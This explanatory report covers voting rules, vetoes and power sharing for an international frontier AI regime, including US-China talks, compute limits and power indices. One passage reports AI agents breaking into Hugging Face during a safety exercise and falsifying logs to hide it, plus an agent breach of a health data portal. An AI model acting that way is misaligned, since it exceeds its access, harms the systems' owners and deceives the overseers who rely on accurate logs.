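# Decision rules, vetoes and power sharing in an international regime for frontier AI

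## What the blocs would have to decide, and where their talks stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. The same system can write software, answer questions in biology or operate a computer for its user, so a government that wants its benefits for medicine also has to deal with its use in warfare and crime. Some of the possible harms cross borders, and an international regime would be the set of rules and bodies through which governments dealt with those harms together. It could be a treaty organisation, a standing council, or a short agreement with a few binding clauses. As of December 2026, no such regime binds both the United States and China.

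The members would be blocs, meaning states or groups of states that bargain and vote as one. The United States and China would presumably each be a bloc on its own. The European Union's 27 member states would have to settle a common position before the EU could vote. Countries such as Britain, India and Japan might form a bloc of their own, join a larger one, or stay out.

A regime's decision rule sets what a proposal needs for the members to adopt it. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, while a simple majority requires more than half. A veto lets one member block a decision alone. Negotiators also have to consider the default, which is what holds if the members decide nothing, and each bloc's outside option, which is what it can achieve alone or with others if the regime refuses it. A bloc that likes the default and has a strong outside option has little reason to give way,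 whatever the voting rule.

### Training compute, and who controls it

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a large body of text and other data well. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model they estimate it as

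C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

One can also calculate the same figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the running time. Nvidia's H200 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them at 40 per cent of that speed would finish the invented run in roughly 104 days. Someone who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can therefore put an upper bound on how much training took place there without seeing the model.

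This is the main attraction of a training compute limit, a cap on the amount of computation a developer may use to train one model. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already uses the same measure in a milder way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it attaches extra duties to such models without forbidding them. But compute is an input, and it gives little indication of how dangerous the finished model is. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model over time, and a fixed limit becomes looser in effect. The members of a regime would have to revisit the limit repeatedly.

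The capacity to build frontier AI is spread very unevenly. Most leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. China has the strongest group outside the United States, and its best-known developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has described the two countries as the only leading players in the field, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

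The gap is wider in chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip China may buy is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and only under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China built its own supply, and that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so. Trump has conceded that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell.

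Europe's strength comes from chipmaking equipment and the size of its market. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the EU can set conditions on any developer that wants to sell to its roughly 450 million inhabitants. Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and Taipei rejects the claim. A regime that counted chip factories towards a bloc's votes would have to decide whose total Taiwan's factories count towards.

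### Seven kinds of decision and three tests

A regime with real powers would have to make at least seven kinds of decision. The decisions differ in how much time members have to agree and in what happens if members never agree.

| Decision | What the members settle | Time they have | Usual default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a training compute limit | How large a training run any developer may carry out | Months | The old limit stands |
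| Ordering an inspection | Which site inspectors enter and what they may see | Days or weeks | The site stays closed |
| Halting a system in an emergency | Which system must stop, and who may restart it | Hours | The system keeps running |
| Punishing a breach | Whether a member broke the rules, and what it pays or loses | Months | No penalty |
| Sharing benefits | Who gets access to models, chips or revenue, and on what terms | Months or years | Each bloc keeps what it has |
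| Admitting members | Who may join, and with what vote | Months or years | The applicant stays outside |
| Amending the rules | Any of the above, including the decision rule itself | Years | The existing rules continue |

In most of these rows, inaction benefits whoever the decision would constrain. The founders could reverse some of these defaults. For example, a limit could fall by a fixed amount each year unless the members vote to hold it, or a suspect system could stay switched off until the members agree to restart it. The choice of default can matter as much as the number of votes required, because it determines which side has to gather them.

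Applying the voting rules to the same three test decisions allows a fair comparison. All three decisions involve invented blocs with invented interests. Bloc A has the leading laboratories and the best chips. Bloc B is second in both and is building its own chip industry. Bloc C has few large laboratories, but it has a rich market and makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The blocs deliberately but loosely resemble the United States, China and the EU, and the examples do not predict how the real governments would vote.

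The first test is tightening a training compute limit. Bloc C proposes to cut the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Bloc B agrees. Bloc A objects because one of its laboratories has planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the new limit would forbid. The members have several months to decide. If they don't, the limit stays at 10²⁷ and the run goes ahead.

The second test is the inspection of a data centre in a bloc that objects. Electricity readings suggest that a site in Bloc B has carried out a training run above the limit. Blocs A and C want inspectors inside within two weeks, before the operator can move equipment or delete records. Bloc B refuses, saying the site also does military work. Bloc B is both the suspect and the objecting member, and it controls access to the site, so even a valid vote against it would not settle how the inspectors would get in.

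The third test is an emergency halt within hours. A system from a Bloc A laboratory is breaking into computer networks in all three blocs. Blocs B and C want every operator to shut it down within six hours. Bloc A's delegate is waiting for instructions from her capital, and the laboratory's engineers suspect the reports are mistaken. A needless halt would cut off hospitals and companies that depend on the system, but waiting too long could let the intrusion spread until no one can stop it.

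Two incidents make the halt more plausible. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, and that Australia later attributed a breach of a government health data portal to an OpenAI agent. No international body had the authority to issue orders in either case.

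### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about frontier AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. So far neither has accepted that the other should have a vote on what it builds.

The talks go back to Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). They held the first session in September. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Because AI safety shares a channel with tariffs and soybeans, the negotiators have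 more to offer each other, but trade disputes can also disrupt the AI talks.

Trump and Xi took up the matter themselves at a summit in Washington at the end of September. The White House released a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the fact sheet included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments announced the channel.

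Neither government has explained which incidents would call for a warning, or what the warning would contain. Several specialists offered VOA their guesses. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and argued that both leaders should be told quickly about anything touching nuclear command.

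Even a well-run channel would cover only the first minutes of the emergency halt in the third test. Bloc A would tell the others what its laboratory's system was doing, or they would tell Bloc A, and each would then decide for itself whether to switch anything off. McGuire thought the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can support.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent raised expectations somewhat before the next summit. In a 10 November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

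Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. It also mentions an agreed "action plan", but that plan covers the relationship as a whole. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on super intelligence but described no specific safety mechanism.

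Trump's remarks went further but were vaguer. He told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

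VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in the same week Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects more to the number of governments at the table than to guardrails as such. A pact between two governments, each free to refuse, would let him veto anything in it, whereas in a regime that included the EU and others, the other members might outvote him. But he also rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and read plainly, that includes a limit on training compute, whoever proposes it.

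The firmest commitment from Shenzhen concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA points out that this agreement does not appear in any of the written statements issued after the talks. The public therefore has only one side's oral summary, with no definition of a "major" operation and no way to check compliance.

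Meanwhile the United States was acting alone to tighten its control over computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. American controls already limited direct sales to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, as the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) records, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Mint adds that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the department that represents the United States in the AI dialogue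 also helped to draft the measure that Beijing most resents.

In terms of regime design, the episode is a clear example of an outside option. Washington can restrict how much training Chinese developers do on American chips without anyone else's vote. China has its own leverage in rare-earth minerals, and shipments of these remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. If he is right, Washington would welcome shared warnings but resist any joint body that could loosen its chip controls.

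It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November, as the White House had promised. VOA had reported that it would probably do so during or around the APEC summit. The leaders did discuss AI there, but neither Xinhua's account nor the reports of Trump's and Bessent's remarks mention a separate session of officials. Both governments had announced the incident channel in September, but in November the Straits Times described it as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. By that measure, the AI talks have shown little success so far.

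### Wider forums

The next occasion for talks is the Group of 20 (G20) summit on 14 and 15 December, at a Trump-owned resort near Miami. Trump says Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), on the Russian site aif.ru. The EU, India, Japan and Brazil also belong to the G20, so most of the likely blocs will be there. The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. These could include AI, but they hardly suggest new controls on it. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Washington had removed much of the agenda's substance and regarded the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

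Other schemes range from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and gives no orders, to proposals for a US-led AI project that allies would join on conditions. China has gone further than either by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders; Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least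 37. They were Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

The signatories that these two accounts name include neither the United States nor any EU member. WAICO therefore appears to bring together one of the two leading producers of frontier AI and many states that mostly use it. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims would equally suit a regulator or a forum for training courses and technical standards.

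Its voting rule would be more informative, but neither account includes the rule or the text of the agreement. If each signatory has one equal vote and a majority decides, the other members could outvote China in an organisation it hosts. If the members decide by consensus, so that a proposal passes only when nobody formally objects, Togo or Brunei could block a proposal as effectively as China could. The agreement may also give the host or the largest contributors a privileged position.

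## How a voting threshold trades deadlock against being outvoted

A voting threshold is the number or share of members who must agree before a group can act. A high threshold protects each member from decisions it opposes, but makes every decision slower and harder to reach. In the best-known analysis of this trade-off, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists Buchanan and Tullock asked which threshold a self-interested person would choose for a group before knowing which side of later votes they would be on.

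### Two costs that move in opposite directions

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, each member faces two kinds of cost. The first is the cost of being outvoted, which is the harm a member can expect from decisions others take against its interests. This cost is greatest if any single member can commit the whole group, shrinks as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity because a member can refuse whatever would hurt it. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with the threshold. It includes the time, effort and concessions that agreement takes, as well as the value of useful bargains that the members fail to strike.

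If n members out of N must agree, then a member's expected cost is

total cost (n) = cost of being outvoted (n) + cost of deciding (n)

and the member prefers the n with the lowest total. In the chapter that sets out the method, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they draw the two costs as curves, add them together and look for the lowest point.

As the voting threshold rises, agreement becomes harder to reach, slowly at first and then steeply. At a low threshold, a member who demands too much for its vote gains little, because the others can turn to someone else. As the threshold approaches the full membership, there are fewer alternatives. Under unanimity every member's consent is needed, so each can try to claim the whole benefit of the deal in return for its vote. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where any 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block a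 change in the permitted use of a plot. An applicant needs the consent of 80 per cent, which is much easier to get than the consent of all, because an owner who turns down compensation may find too few neighbours willing to join the protest and end up with nothing.

The figures below are invented. They show the expected costs to one member of a ten-member regime, in arbitrary units.

| Members who must agree | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
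|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of being outvoted | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of deciding | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 28 | 20 | 15 | **13** | 16 | 30 |
| Total if being outvoted costs 20 times as much | 503 | 324 | 186 | 89 | 35 | **30** |
| Total if deciding costs 5 times as much | 40 | **36** | 39 | 49 | 76 | 150 |

In the ordinary case, this member does best if eight must agree. It prefers unanimity if a lost vote would be ruinous, and six if delay would be very harmful. Buchanan and Tullock concluded from the same reasoning that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decisions. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that alter or remove established rights, and to accept lower thresholds for most ordinary public business.

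Opening a military data centre to foreign inspectors clearly resembles the removal of a right. The emergency halt is harder to classify. Each hour spent reaching a decision adds to the harm from delay, which favours a low threshold, but Bloc A would also lose a great deal if the others shut down its laboratory's system by mistake, which favours a high one. When delay and being outvoted would both do serious harm, even the best available rule may be a bad one.

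The method also shows how an outside option limits the choice of rule. Suppose the member in the table expects a cost of 18 if there is no regime. In the ordinary case, it would join if seven, eight or nine members had to agree. It would stay out at six for fear of being outvoted, and at ten because the members would decide too little to justify the effort. If its cost without a regime were 12, it would not join at any threshold in the table.

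### When members want very different things

Buchanan and Tullock regarded a simple majority as just one threshold among many, but later theorists gave it a stronger defence. As *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* recounts, Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority is the best rule in symmetric settings, which roughly means that members are alike in their chances of favouring a proposal and in what they stand to gain or lose. The best threshold changes when winners and losers have unequal stakes. If each loser loses twice as much as each winner gains, a proposal with k supporters among n members benefits the group as a whole only when k is greater than 2 × (n − k), which means more than two-thirds must be in favour.

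*On the Optimal Majority Rule* finds a similar trade-off in a model where proposals come up at random until one wins enough votes. A large committee waits too long if it requires unanimity, and accepts poor proposals it should have passed over if it requires only a weak majority.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this kind of reasoning to states. They argue that all existing voting systems are unsatisfactory, chiefly because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. They call the harm from being outvoted an "exploitation cost", in passages quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. They predict that groups of similar states will choose weaker voting rules and, by the same logic, groups with divergent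 interests will choose stricter ones. Being outvoted by similar states usually does a state little harm because they want roughly what it wants, but a state with unusual interests can lose a lot, and may lose repeatedly to the same majority.

Posner and Sykes also expect patient states, which put more weight on the future, to accept lower voting thresholds, presumably because such states can tolerate losing a vote today in return for winning later ones. They think richer states will tend to be more patient. This might make a low threshold easier for the United States and the EU to accept, but only if each expects to win often enough.

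Divergent interests also make decisions harder to reach. Buchanan and Tullock observed that near-unanimity requires more bargaining than a sharply divided community can manage, yet its members are too afraid of one another to accept a lower threshold. They advised such communities to decide fewer things together. Applied to the United States and China, this advice supports a regime with a short list of joint decisions.

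A more serious difficulty in applying their theory to frontier AI is that Buchanan and Tullock assume members choose the rule without knowing who will win or lose under it. Governments already know a good deal about this. Bloc A, for example, can see that a training compute limit would constrain its own laboratories first. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them has a clear advantage when the members write the rules. The risks of deadlock and of being outvoted explain why the threshold matters so much to each bloc, but they don't show that the blocs would agree on one.

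### The gridlock interval

Veto-player theory drops the assumption of ignorance and uses what each member wants to work out which policies the group could change. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed the theory, defines a "veto player" as any person or body whose agreement is needed to replace the policy in force. Broadly, the more veto players there are and the more their preferences differ, the fewer changes are possible.

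Suppose the three invented blocs must choose a policy on a scale from 0, meaning no limit on training, to 10, meaning a full halt. Bloc A's ideal is 2, Bloc B's is 5 and Bloc C's is 9. Each bloc prefers whichever of two options is closer to its ideal. They vote on whether to replace the current policy with a proposed alternative.

Under unanimity, a policy of 6 cannot change. A and B would prefer 5, but C refuses because 5 is further from its ideal. A and B both refuse a move up to 7. The same thing happens at every point from 2 to 9, because anything stricter is worse for A and anything looser is worse for C. All three want to move in the same direction only when the policy is outside that range. At 1, for example, they would all accept 2. The range from 2 to 9 is the gridlock interval, the set of existing policies that a given decision rule cannot change.

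Now suppose that a proposal needs A's consent and one other vote. A policy between 2 and 5 is still stuck, because A vetoes anything stricter and neither B nor C will help A loosen it. If the policy is above 5, A and B can loosen it together and C cannot stop them. The gridlock interval therefore shrinks to the range from 2 to 5. The policies that this rule frees from deadlock can only be loosened, so A gains a great deal from being the only member with a veto.

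With a two-of-three majority, the interval shrinks to the single point 5. B and C can tighten any policy below it, and A and B can loosen any policy above it. At 5, B opposes every change, and neither A nor C can find another partner. B's influence comes entirely from its middle position, not from any formal privilege. If its ideal moved to 3, the stable policy would move there too.

| Decision rule | Policies it cannot change | What it can adopt from a default of 0 | What it can adopt from a default of 3 |
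|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 to 9 | Anything above 0 and below 4 | Nothing |
| A plus one other bloc | 2 to 5 | Anything above 0 and below 4 | Nothing |
| Any two of three | Only 5 | Anything above 0 and below 10 | Anything above 3 and below 7 |

With three equal blocs, there is no threshold between a majority and unanimity. Negotiators who wanted something in between would have to admit more members, give members unequal votes or grant some of them a veto.

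### Why the starting point matters

The last two columns of the table show how much the outcome depends on the default. If the default is no limit (0), Bloc A will accept any policy above 0 and below 4, because all of these are closer to its ideal of 2. B and C also prefer these policies to 0, so unanimity can produce a limit, though a fairly weak one by their standards. If the default is 3, unanimity cannot change it.

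A modest first agreement can make a stricter one impossible under the same voting rule. With no limit in place, B and C might get A to agree to 3.9. But if the blocs had already adopted 3 as a stopgap that would continue if the talks failed, A could keep it by rejecting anything stricter.

Within the range that everyone would accept, the outcome depends on who writes the proposal. If A writes it, A will propose 2, and the others will accept because they prefer 2 to 0. If C can make a single final offer, it will ask for just under 4, but A would accept only if it believed C would not come back the next day with an offer A liked better. Controlling the agenda can therefore help a bloc almost as much as a better default. If the default were a full halt, unanimity would allow only policies between 8 and 10, which would give C most of the advantage without any change in votes.

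The example leaves out trades. Bloc C might offer its chipmaking machines on easier terms if A accepts a limit of 5, and A might accept the package despite disliking the limit. Such deals can break a deadlock under unanimity, but they also bring back the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock worried about, since A would have reason to exaggerate how much the limit would hurt. Splitting a deal into several small exchanges might reduce this problem. In Buchanan and Tullock's two-person model of trade, this leaves less at stake each time, so neither party gains as much by holding out.

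### How a fixed compute limit drifts

As training methods improve, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models, and the voting rule determines when the members can tighten it. Suppose, as an invented example, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, though the actual rate may be faster or slower. After one year, a developer under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. After about 3.3 years, the limit would allow what a limit of 10²⁷ allowed at the start. If Bloc C won the first test and cut the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶, better algorithms would cancel the cut in that time, or in about 6.6 years if each halving took two years.

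Suppose that this drift lowers the policy's strictness by half a point a year on the policy scale, and that the blocs, starting from no limit, have unanimously adopted 3.5. The policy in force falls to 3 after one year, 2.5 after two and 2 after three. B and C want to repair it from the first year, but A refuses because each year of drift brings the policy closer to what A originally wanted. All three blocs agree that the policy has become too weak only in the fourth year, when it reaches 1.5.

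Even then the repair is small, because at 1.5 the limit is half a point below A's ideal and A will accept nothing above 2.5. The limit drifts down again, and two years later it is back at 1.5. If the blocs act each time it reaches that point, unanimity keeps it between 1.5 and 2.5, although two of the three blocs want 5 or more. B and C could wait until it fell to 1, when A would accept anything below 3, but the limit would be weaker in the meantime.

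The rule that requires A's consent and one other vote produces the same drift, since A can still block every repair. Under a two-of-three majority, B and C would restore the policy to 5 as soon as it slipped to 4.5. A veto over changes to a fixed limit therefore becomes more valuable each year to a bloc in A's position, which never has to propose a weaker limit or defend one in public. If the limit tightened automatically each year, A would have to propose and defend a change if it wanted a weaker one.

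### The rules that existing organisations use

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary of the data, about 45 per cent use majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting, in which members cast different numbers of votes. The majority group includes organisations that require more than half the votes, as long as no state can block a decision alone.

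The number of founding members predicts an organisation's voting rule quite well. Blake and Payton used a statistical model to estimate the chance of each rule. For an organisation outside security and economics with no major power among its founders, the estimated chance of unanimity was about 50 per cent with five founding members, about 25 per cent with 15, and nearly zero with more than 40. We would expect this pattern if decisions become much harder to reach as more governments have to agree.

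Organisations that dealt with security were also 48 percentage points more likely to use unanimity, all else equal. Banks and funds overwhelmingly chose weighted votes, which help to attract the states that supply the money. Having a major power among the founders raised the chance of weighted voting by eight percentage points. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

An AI regime with a few blocs and a strong security element would resemble organisations that usually choose unanimity. Having two major powers might push it towards weighted voting. But these patterns reflect what founding governments were willing to sign, which is weak evidence about how well the rules would control frontier AI.

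Another reason to choose unanimity, according to Blake and Payton, is that members need less machinery to enforce a decision when every government has agreed to it, because none has much reason to ignore it at first. An outvoted government may refuse to comply, as Bloc B could in the second test. Buchanan and Tullock wrote mainly about citizens under a common government, and they gave this problem little attention in their theory. But unanimity makes it hard for an organisation to respond when circumstances change, as it must when a compute limit drifts.

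States can also protect themselves by keeping the right to leave, which Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans describe as insurance for weak states that fear being outvoted later. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of founding charters with unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those with weighted voting. Governments seem to accept a weaker veto more readily when they can leave.

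Blake and Payton's dataset records only one rule for each organisation, the one its founders chose for ordinary decisions in its highest body. That simplifies organisations such as the EU, whose member governments decide unanimously on tax and security but by qualified majority on many other matters. Blake and Payton found no clear information for about a fifth of the eligible organisations. Economic organisations and those founded by major powers were easier to document, so the data may overrepresent them.

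Gould (2016) points out that the classification also has no separate category for consensus. Many organisations with a majority rule on paper rarely hold a vote. Payton argued in an earlier paper that governments in these organisations bargain "in the shadow of the vote". They know who would win a vote and adjust their demands to reflect that. On that view, the formal threshold affects the result even when nobody uses it, but a count of formal rules cannot show how members usually reach decisions.

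Evidence about performance is more limited. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed people who work at international organisations. According to Forethought, respondents rated organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems and gave better ratings to those with autonomous secretariats, meaning permanent staffs that can act with some independence from the members.

The result fits the theory that high thresholds make decisions harder to reach, but it rests on insiders' impressions, and the decision rule may not be the cause. If states choose strict rules where their interests diverge most, as Posner and Sykes predict, then organisations that use consensus will often have harder problems to solve. Their poor ratings could come from the disagreements that led the founders to choose consensus, and replacing the rule would leave those disagreements in place.

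Negotiators can make a lower voting threshold acceptable by changing other features of the institution. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) compare international institutions along five dimensions: who belongs, which issues they cover, how far they centralise tasks, how members control decisions (which includes voting) and how easily the arrangement can adapt. They explain the differences by factors such as the number of states involved, conflicts over who gains, enforcement problems and uncertainty.

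Restricting majority voting to narrow issues can make being outvoted easier to accept. Forethought, citing earlier scholarship, notes that the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were among the first international bodies to adopt majority voting. Their powers were limited, and member states were often represented by technical experts, who accepted majority decisions more easily than diplomats did. Members of an AI regime could let a majority decide how to measure training compute while requiring unanimity on the compute limit itself.

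Members could also create a strong staff without giving up their vetoes. Hooghe and Marks (2014) treat these as separate choices and note that an organisation with an independent secretariat may keep the national veto. The staff could publish a yearly estimate of how far the compute limit had drifted, even if only a unanimous vote could correct the limit. Bloc A might still object to leaving measurement to experts or to a majority, because counting more kinds of computation towards the limit would tighten it just as lowering the number would.

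## How votes are weighted, and how much power a share gives

Unequal votes give negotiators options between a majority and unanimity, even with only three blocs. But the blocs have to agree on what the votes should reflect, and each will prefer a measure on which it does well. More votes do not always bring more influence. Depending on the threshold, a bloc with 25 of 100 votes can have as much influence as a bloc with 40, or none.

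### What the votes could reflect

| Basis | Blocs it favours | How a bloc could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | Rich blocs that are willing to pay | Overprice what it contributes in kind, or refuse a rival's money |
| Computing capacity | The United States, then China | Count rented or idle chips, or withhold chips from a rival |
| Population | India and China | Recruit populous partners into its bloc |
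| Economic size | The United States or China, depending on the measure | Lobby for a convenient formula |
| Negotiation | Whichever bloc the others need most | Exaggerate its readiness to walk away |

Linking votes to money gives rich blocs a reason to pay. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) cites a model of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In that model, rich countries contribute more willingly when the money brings them control. But existing members can turn down money that would bring a rival more votes. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that China has increased its contributions where other members allow it to, which is in the parts of the international lenders where extra money brings few or no extra votes.

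Weighting votes by computing capacity would tie them most closely to what the regime governs, but it would reward blocs for building what the regime is meant to limit. It would also let one bloc reduce another's votes. For example, Washington's November rule on remote access to chips could have reduced China's votes as well as its computing power if the regime had counted chips by who uses them. False reporting might be less of a problem than it first appears, since a bloc that sought votes by exaggerating its capacity would also invite more inspections.

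Population is harder to manipulate, but the United States has fewer people than the EU and about a quarter as many as India or China, so it would be unlikely to accept population as the main basis. If votes depended on economic size, countries would instead dispute the formula for measuring it. The IMF's formula, as Forethought describes it, uses a blend of national output at market exchange rates (60 per cent) and output adjusted for local prices (40 per cent). The American economy is larger on the first measure and the Chinese on the second. The formula also counts openness to trade, the variability of a country's foreign receipts and its reserves. Petróczy notes, however, that members' actual shares differ substantially from those the formula would give.

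Governments can also negotiate voting weights directly instead of using a formula, as EU members did in the Treaty of Nice. This avoids arguments over measurement but leaves no agreed principle for revising the weights later.

Most of these bases give small members very few votes, so some organisations give every member a few equal votes as well. An IMF amendment reproduced by the Australian Parliament divides 5.502 per cent of all votes equally among the members. With 191 members, each gets only about 0.03 per cent of the total this way.

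### Measuring power

A power index measures how often a member's vote is the one that decides the outcome. The Banzhaf index starts with every coalition that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The index for member i is

βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which i is critical, and n is the number of members.

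The Shapley-Shubik index instead imagines the members declaring their support one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which a given member is pivotal:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!]

The sum covers every group that loses without i but wins once i joins, and s is the group's size before i joins.

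Suppose the invented blocs A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 votes.

| Votes needed | Coalitions that win | Shapley-Shubik index (A, B, C) | Banzhaf index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two, or all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 61 | A and B, A and C, or all three | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 70 | A and B, or all three | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 76 | Only all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

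At a threshold of 51 votes, A's extra votes give it no extra power, because any two blocs can win. At 61, B and C together are one vote short, so A has a veto. A is critical to all three winning coalitions, while B and C are critical to one each, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The blocs could declare support in six orders. A is pivotal in the four where it does not come first, and the second bloc to declare is pivotal in the other two.

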